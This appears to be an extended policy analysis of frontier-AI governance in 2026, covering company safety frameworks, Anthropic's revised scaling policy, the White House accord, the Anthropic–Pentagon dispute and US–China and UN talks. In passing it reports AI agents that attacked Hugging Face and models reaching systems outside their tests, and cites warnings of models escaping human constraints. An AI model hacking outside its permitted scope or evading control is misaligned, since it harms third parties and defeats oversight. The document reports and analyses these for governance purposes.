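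A US antitrust exemption would not protect developers under EU competition law. The EU stopped approving individual agreements in 2004, and it informally protects standards that competitors write together only if they concern sustainability, as Constantin reports.

Altman welcomed federal safety rules in September, but said OpenAI could start safety work before Congress passed a law or anyone granted an exemption, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). He is right about most safety work. A company can test its models more thoroughly, admit outside evaluators or delay a training run without asking its competitors. Altman acknowledged that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

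His argument is weakest for a binding joint limit on speed, the measure that would do most to solve the prisoner's dilemma. Congress could largely remove the legal obstacle by imposing the limit itself, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. A statute would also bind developers that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, but only those subject to US law.

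## What companies have promised and whether they keep to it

Until Congress passes a law, the main limits on US frontier developers are a few state laws and the companies' own promises. Companies can make promises quickly because only a handful of executives have to agree. Six companies signed a safety accord at the White House 70 days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. California's SB 53 moved fast for a law, but its first duties still took effect a year after it was introduced.

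A company can drop a promise as quickly as it made it, and regulators usually cannot fine it for breaking one. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that treating such promises, a form of "soft law", as permanent could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

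In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration announced eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test models before release, protect model weights from theft, mark AI-generated content and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

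These promises were supposed to be temporary. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. President Joe Biden issued the order in October 2023, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has not passed the legislation.

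In May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul. The companies included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or release the model.

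### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets four capability thresholds. Two concern help with chemical or biological weapons, one concerns models with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research.

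A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress has doubled in speed, automated research is plausibly a major cause, and further acceleration is likely.

Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective computation then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the speed, it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

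If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, the policy works roughly like this:

1. Staff assess the risk and the safeguards. If a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than any Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days.
2. Anthropic plans several safeguards for this level. They include central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models.
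3. If the public version of a risk report leaves out information that outside researchers would need to judge it, at least one independent reviewer must get a nearly complete version. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the safeguards are adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report.

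The policy makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to meet them by itself. For example, the policy recommends that a developer at this threshold be able to argue convincingly that not even its own chief executive could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

METR's October study suggests that the threshold is hard to apply. Its central estimate, that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, would put the company right at the threshold, but the plausible range extends well above and below it. The policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained progress seen without much help from AI, which is not quite the comparison METR made. Honest people could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and the company itself decides.

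Anthropic also writes the definition, which it revised in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold does not apply if AI greatly speeds up research but something else keeps overall progress constant. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change may well be sensible, but it illustrates the concern in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) that AI providers increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems.

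### How companies score against their promises

Many companies missed the Seoul deadline. Four more companies had joined the original 16 by early 2025, and METR counted 12 of the 20 with published frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu were among those without one. xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish the policy within three months, but it took six.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. It used a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight promises and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

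A zero in this study means that a company had not publicly shown that it kept a promise. The company may still have kept it, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. So the study probably underestimates compliance, especially on security. But if nobody outside a company can tell whether it kept a promise, the promise does little to reassure a government or a competitor.

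*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) assessed the quality of the promises themselves, scoring the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could make much of the improvement without new ideas. Almost no company gave a numerical limit on the risk it would accept. Almost none specified the capability level at which it would pause development either, though the Seoul commitments had asked for something very close to this.

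The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts reviewed eight developers on 35 indicators, such as their risk assessments, whistleblower policies and plans for controlling much more capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies a D or D−. No company did better than a D on plans for controlling future systems. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and the grades depend on the experts' judgment, so the ranking is more informative than the exact grades.

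Companies and their critics can also disagree about what a promise means. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish its first safety document, a short one, until about three weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the March version experimental and maintained that it was keeping its promises. The Seoul commitments provide no way to settle the dispute, whereas a law would normally define "release" and a court could decide whether Google had complied.

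None of these studies could check what companies did in private. Evaluators embedded in a company can check some of this conduct, and Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its compliance about once a year. But that review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the results were safe.

### The commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic replaced its original promise before reaching the highest thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional commitment.

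| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy the model | Explain the risk; delay only in certain situations |
| Future safeguards | Required levels, but the higher ones largely undefined | Public goals for Anthropic and stricter recommendations for the industry |
| Regular public account of overall risk | Reports tied to particular capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |
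| Outside review | Expert input | Full review required for highly capable models if the public report is heavily redacted |

Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If competitors are three months behind, the commitment may last about three months.

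In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. A single secretive or careless competitor releases it from this commitment. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it could do that without a policy.

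One of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that the thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a lengthy laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

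Anthropic also blamed slow government action. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to impose the same safeguards on everyone, but the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. A company acting alone may also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organization RAND judged it "currently not possible" to protect model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states, and thought doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

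Anthropic argued that a careful developer that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace, and could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Its earlier policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them, so its old commitment was never as firm as many people believed, and the change was smaller than it looked. OpenAI added a similar provision for lowering safeguards to its own framework in April 2025.

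In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a British research organization that studies AI policy, cautiously welcomed the change. In its view, a company should admit its limits rather than maintain commitments it will not follow, and the new reports make Anthropic's decisions more transparent. But the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

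Critics were much harsher by November. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision as evidence. The signatories included computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark, along with people who want faster AI development, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). More than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

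The timing is the critics' best argument. A conditional promise is useful because the company decides what to do before it faces a deadline, a product awaiting release or a close competitor. Anthropic changed the promise in February, and by October METR thought the pace of the company's progress might have doubled. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can go ahead if it explains its reasoning and neither of the two situations applies. The new policy also seems hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic made in Seoul, which did not depend on what competitors did.

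The statement is less convincing as a comparison of Anthropic with its competitors. No company did better than Anthropic in the AI Safety Index, and no other developer has kept an unconditional commitment to pause through a test as difficult as this one. If the old promise would have failed under pressure anyway, Anthropic gave governments useful information by admitting it early. Governments now know that they cannot count on a voluntary pause by the company that has talked most about pausing.

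### Why easy revision is a weakness

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, or about once every 128 days, which is almost exactly the current doubling time of the time horizon. No legislature revises its laws nearly that often, so by speed alone a company's policy easily passes the revision test.

Many of the revisions corrected mistakes. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to as much as six, because teams were spending time on frequent tests rather than better ones. But companies write the rules they have to follow, so outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or just makes the rule easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded protection against sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4,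 the first model it held to that standard. Its reason was plausible, since it was concerned about large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, rather than a few employees stealing the model. If a regulator had had to approve the change, it could have asked why Anthropic made it so close to the release.

California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its framework almost as quickly as it could change a voluntary policy, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

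The law still allows a company to promise less. Anthropic meets the legal requirements mainly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Promises that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore remain voluntary. A stronger law could set a minimum that companies cannot revise, or require an outside body to approve any change that weakens a safeguard.

### The White House accord

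The newest promises are in a voluntary framework for frontier models, which the White House and several leading developers had agreed on by August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy and that the government did not publish the rules. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether companies follow them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is public. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He signed the accord with the heads of Anthropic (Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

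According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the short "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and for earning the trust of its customers and everyone else. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to have processes for resolving problems promptly, with four layers of controls and audits.

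| Layer | What each company agreed to do | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run and which results are unacceptable |
| Internal team | Empower a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
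| Outside auditor or evaluator | Work with an independent organization that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working | Who chooses it, what it can see and whether it can publish |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | How quickly the committee has to act |

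The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update safety standards as models improve. According to the accord, these steps may become law "over time", but the signatories committed to them either way.

The requirement about hacking reflects recent incidents, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which models reached systems outside their tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The internal team also addresses a real problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A team that can only warn executives might not have changed this, so the meaning of "empower" matters a great deal.

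Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks its reputation and the president's anger, but not a fine. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord mentions no consequences for breaking it, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The accord also sets no deadlines, so a company that has not hired an auditor by December, or even a year after that, has not clearly broken its promise.

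The law may still apply to some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. But it would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses.

Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", Basu reports, while White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The public probably expects more than the accord offers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken about ten days earlier, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

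The clearest progress by December was that Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in embedded evaluators. The accord probably deserves little credit for this, because both companies had promised to do it before they signed. OpenAI's board committee on safety also dates from 2024. The accord could matter more at Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but it does not require them to report publicly on what they have done.

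The government has not yet set up a way to check either. Trump said at the signing that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Such senior officials could pressure companies, but they would need technical staff and access to the auditors' findings to know when to do so.

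### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's promises can also bring it into conflict with its government. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government normally uses this label for suppliers that a foreign adversary could exploit for spying or sabotage. The label can bar a company's products from military systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

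The courts have so far disagreed about the designation, which the government made under two different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

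The government can reasonably argue that it should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a military cannot easily depend on a supplier that might refuse a lawful use in the middle of an operation. Anthropic can also reasonably decline to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could have settled the disagreement by buying from someone else. The designation went further by also threatening Anthropic's business with other companies that work for the military.

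This could make developers less willing to set limits on the use of their models, or to discuss them openly with the government. Some cooperation has continued. Anthropic worked with the government to test Claude Fable 5 before its June release, and Amodei signed the White House accord four days after losing the appeal.

The appeals court's reasoning may cause a more lasting problem. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. But many of the safeguards that developers promise depend on this ability, because developers must be able to update filters, close accounts and withdraw a dangerous model. The government also relied on this ability in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable and Mythos. The Pentagon could avoid the risk by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers. Anthropic could not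 then interfere with a military operation, but it would also find it much harder to notice misuse or correct a fault.

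## Agreements between governments

No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and US legislators have little power over a model trained and run in Shanghai. Rules that cover both countries need an agreement between their governments. Governments can agree to talk, test models together, make political pledges, or accept duties that bind them under international law. So far, they have found binding duties much harder to agree on than the other three.

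| Effort | What it asks of governments | Members | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Talk | All 193 UN member states | 21 months from agreement to first meeting | A forum, but no rules |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talk and warn each other | 2 | 4 months from the Beijing summit to the agreement | No public rule on which incidents to report |
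| Network of government testing institutes | Test models together | 10 founders | 6 months from agreement to first meeting | Three joint tests by mid-2025, mainly to improve methods |
| AI summits | Make political pledges | 28 countries in 2023, 86 in 2026 | 5 months to prepare the first | Non-binding declarations |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Accept binding duties | 57 countries and the EU negotiated it | 25 months to negotiate | Not yet in force at the end of 2025 |
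| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Accept binding duties, if most members get their way | 128 | 13 years | A decision to draft a text by 2028 |

### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration required almost nothing of them, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both endorsed its description of the danger.

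In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU went further by agreeing to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part but did not sign.

The declaration from that next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025, did not include the thresholds. France had shifted the agenda towards investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries signed the declaration, including China, but the United States and the UK refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the UK thought the text contained too little on national security and the practical side of global governance.

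India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and prioritized economic development and wider access to AI. This time the United States, the UK and China all signed the declaration, along with 83 other countries. It listed voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitments.

The official names reflect the change in aims. The Bletchley Park meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit", the Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit" and the New Delhi meeting the "AI Impact Summit". The number of signatories tripled as the declarations moved away from catastrophic risk, as one would expect if governments most readily sign declarations that commit them to the least. The broader agenda brought in many developing countries that had no part in the first summit. But the gap between summits grew from six months to nine and then twelve, while AI progress was accelerating.

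### Testing the same model in several countries

The Seoul summit also led to an international network of government AI testing institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

By then the American, British and Singaporean institutes had run a first joint test. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released four months earlier, for general knowledge, command of several languages and a tendency to make up facts missing from a text. They mainly wanted to learn whether different institutes would get the same results from the same model, and found that small differences in method could change the scores.

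A second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to work slightly less well in languages other than English, and human reviewers caught errors by the AI systems that graded the answers. The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested whether AI agents would leak private data, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The results again depended on choices such as how many attempts each agent was allowed.

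This work is useful because, if two countries ever agree to limit what a model can do, they will have to measure its abilities in the same way. Even institutes in friendly countries can get different scores for the same public model, and two rival powers would disagree far more.

The joint tests have not given governments early warning, though, because the models tested were already public. An institute still needs its own arrangement with a developer to see an unreleased model. In December 2025 the members also renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had removed from their own names earlier that year.

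### The UN dialogue and the European convention

In September 2024, governments agreed, as part of the broader Global Digital Compact, to hold a UN dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up the dialogue in August 2025, in the same resolution that created the UN's scientific panel, and the first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists the earlier steps, which included an advisory body, its two reports and two other General Assembly resolutions.

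The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the dialogue as the first in which every country has a seat. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The agenda included the social effects of AI, safety, and help for countries that lack computing power and skilled staff. Like the panel, the dialogue does not cover military AI.

The resolution calls for a summary from the two chairs, not a treaty. At a second meeting, due in New York in 2027, the chairs are supposed to look for "common understandings" on which subjects deserve priority. If they succeed, the UN will have an agreed list of priorities more than two and a half years after deciding to hold the dialogue. The panel's next yearly report could give governments something more specific to discuss.

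The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, has produced the only international treaty devoted to AI. The treaty requires governments to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, people must be able to challenge important decisions that rely on AI. Governments can exempt national security, and each decides how to apply the rules to private companies.

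Negotiators finished the text of the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2024. The United States, the UK and the EU signed it that September, the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. But by signing, a government only indicates that it intends to join. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that threshold by the end of 2025. Because so few ratifications are needed, the delay had little to do with disagreement over the text. Each government ratifies through a separate domestic process, often including a vote in parliament, and few seem to have treated it as urgent. Even in force, the convention would do little about a model that can attack power stations, because it sets no limits on what frontier models can do.

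### What the United States and China agreed

Two governments can move faster than 57. US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The contacts then lapsed until President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new channels announced during that visit as uncertain.

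China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Days later Xi made a state visit to Washington. The White House then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

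The two governments still describe the arrangement differently. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry called the forum an AI dialogue. In a speech before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary did not mention this, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

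Neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents it covers or what should happen after an alert. They need a rule for which incidents to report. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite data from an international monitor that recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024. If the two governments reported every such incident, they would exchange more than 20 messages a day and soon stop reading them. If each reports only the incidents it considers serious, it can leave out any that embarrass it.

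Political scientist Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing might have suspected the US government. US officials could have corrected them only after learning from OpenAI what had happened, and OpenAI disclosed its role 13 days after the test began. A hotline between governments will therefore work quickly only if each country's developers have to report such incidents to their own government quickly. It is doubtful that current state laws required OpenAI to report the attack at all.

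Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But Bessent also described the agreement as covering "major" military operations, and nobody has explained what counts as major or how much a human has to do. An officer given five seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system would be involved but would have little control over the decision.

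Trump said the US and Chinese leaders also favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Three days before the meeting, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

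### China's stated position

Chinese officials have been more willing than Trump to discuss catastrophic risks in public. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

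The essay does not commit the government to anything, but Qiushi would probably not have printed it if the leadership found the subject unacceptable. Its publication gives Chinese officials room to discuss limits on AI without seeming disloyal or alarmist.

China also has a diplomatic interest in AI governance. It wants the UN at the centre of any global system and has proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. By leading such bodies, China can shape their rules and find customers for its models. These interests do not mean its concern about safety is insincere, but a better test of its sincerity would be whether it accepts limits on its own developers that other countries can check.

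### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts especially harmful arms, decided to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start drafting rules.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries have until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons, and that they have not settled whether it will be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. More than 100 countries favoured new law, and seven of them proposed negotiating a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). But the talks are held under a convention whose 128 members decide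 by consensus, so one objection can block a deal. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed stronger terms, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump had agreed with Xi that humans should take part in military decisions, so his administration apparently accepted that principle but did not want a treaty to enforce it.

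The consensus rule alone does not explain the delay. Under the same rule, the members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently in 1995, before armies depended on them. Autonomous drones are much more valuable to the countries that build them.

Most of the members could still negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a landmine ban gave up on the convention in 1996 and did this, signing a treaty 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatize them, but without those three countries it would not bind several of the militaries most likely to use them.

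### What two successful treaties had

Treaties can take less than 13 years. The table shows how long four earlier ones took, from the start of formal talks to the day they came into effect, and converts that time into doublings of today's AI time horizon.

| Agreement | Formal talks began | Took effect | Months | Doublings at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, limits on nuclear missiles | November 1969 | October 1972 | 35 | 8 |
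| Early warning of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | October 1986 | 3 | 1 |
| Montreal Protocol, protection of the ozone layer | December 1986 | January 1989 | 25 | 6 |
| Ban on anti-personnel landmines | October 1996 | March 1999 | 29 | 7 |

The count of months excludes the time before talks began, which can be far longer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later, in September 1987. Scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 but had not yet proved its cause, so the negotiators also faced an evidence dilemma.

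The ozone negotiators had some advantages that negotiators on AI lack. CFCs brought in only about 2% of revenue at DuPont, the largest producer, and chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. An AI company has no harmless substitute to sell in place of a more capable model, and its whole business may depend on selling such models. Countries that joined the protocol also stopped buying CFCs from those that stayed out. Such trade penalties would be harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download for free.

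Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, even when the factories emitting them are hidden. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

The most useful part of the protocol for AI may be its revision procedure. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on substances the protocol already covers, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries that vote. The new limits bind all members about six months later, without further ratification. In 1990, less than three years after agreeing to halve their use of CFCs, the members decided to phase them out. An AI treaty could let its members update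 a compute threshold or a list of tests in the same way. It would then have some chance of passing the revision test, even though negotiating the treaty would take years.

SALT I resembles the present situation more closely, because it involved two rivals that did not trust each other. The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors, so the two countries relied on "national technical means", mainly spy satellites, to count each other's missile launchers. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were meant to monitor.

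AI shares some of these conditions. Two countries lead, and satellites can find a large data centre from its buildings, cooling equipment and power supply. But unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a data centre may be training a dangerous model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Developers can also copy a finished model onto a few storage drives, which no satellite could find.

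Verification worked for SALT I, but the agreement froze only the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. An AI agreement that limited only the number or size of data centres could fail in the same way, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

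### Whether only a crisis will break the deadlock

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress towards global governance may be possible only in a crisis, once inaction clearly costs governments more than cooperation. The London think tank identifies several obstacles:

- The United States has little reason to accept international limits on its leading industry, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to secret model weights.
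- International bodies have few means of enforcement, and those that work by consensus tend to settle for the lowest common denominator.
- Companies have far more money and expertise than regulators. The UK announced £100 million over two years for its testing institute, less than the major private developers spend in a week.
- Governments trust different sources of information and often cannot agree on basic facts about the risks.

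Events in summer and autumn 2026 partly support Chatham House's argument. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and 66 days later the White House announced the incident channel with China, which is very fast for two rival powers. But the attack cannot have been the only cause, because the Beijing summit had already produced new channels in May, and Reuters reported the plan for an AI dialogue on the same day as OpenAI's disclosure.

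The two governments also agreed only to talk and to warn each other. Neither accepted a limit on its developers, and the United States kept tightening its chip controls. Chatham House could reply, perhaps rightly, that an attack that hurt nobody is not the kind of crisis it had in mind. That reply would make its argument difficult to test, because its defenders can call any crisis that produces no treaty too small.

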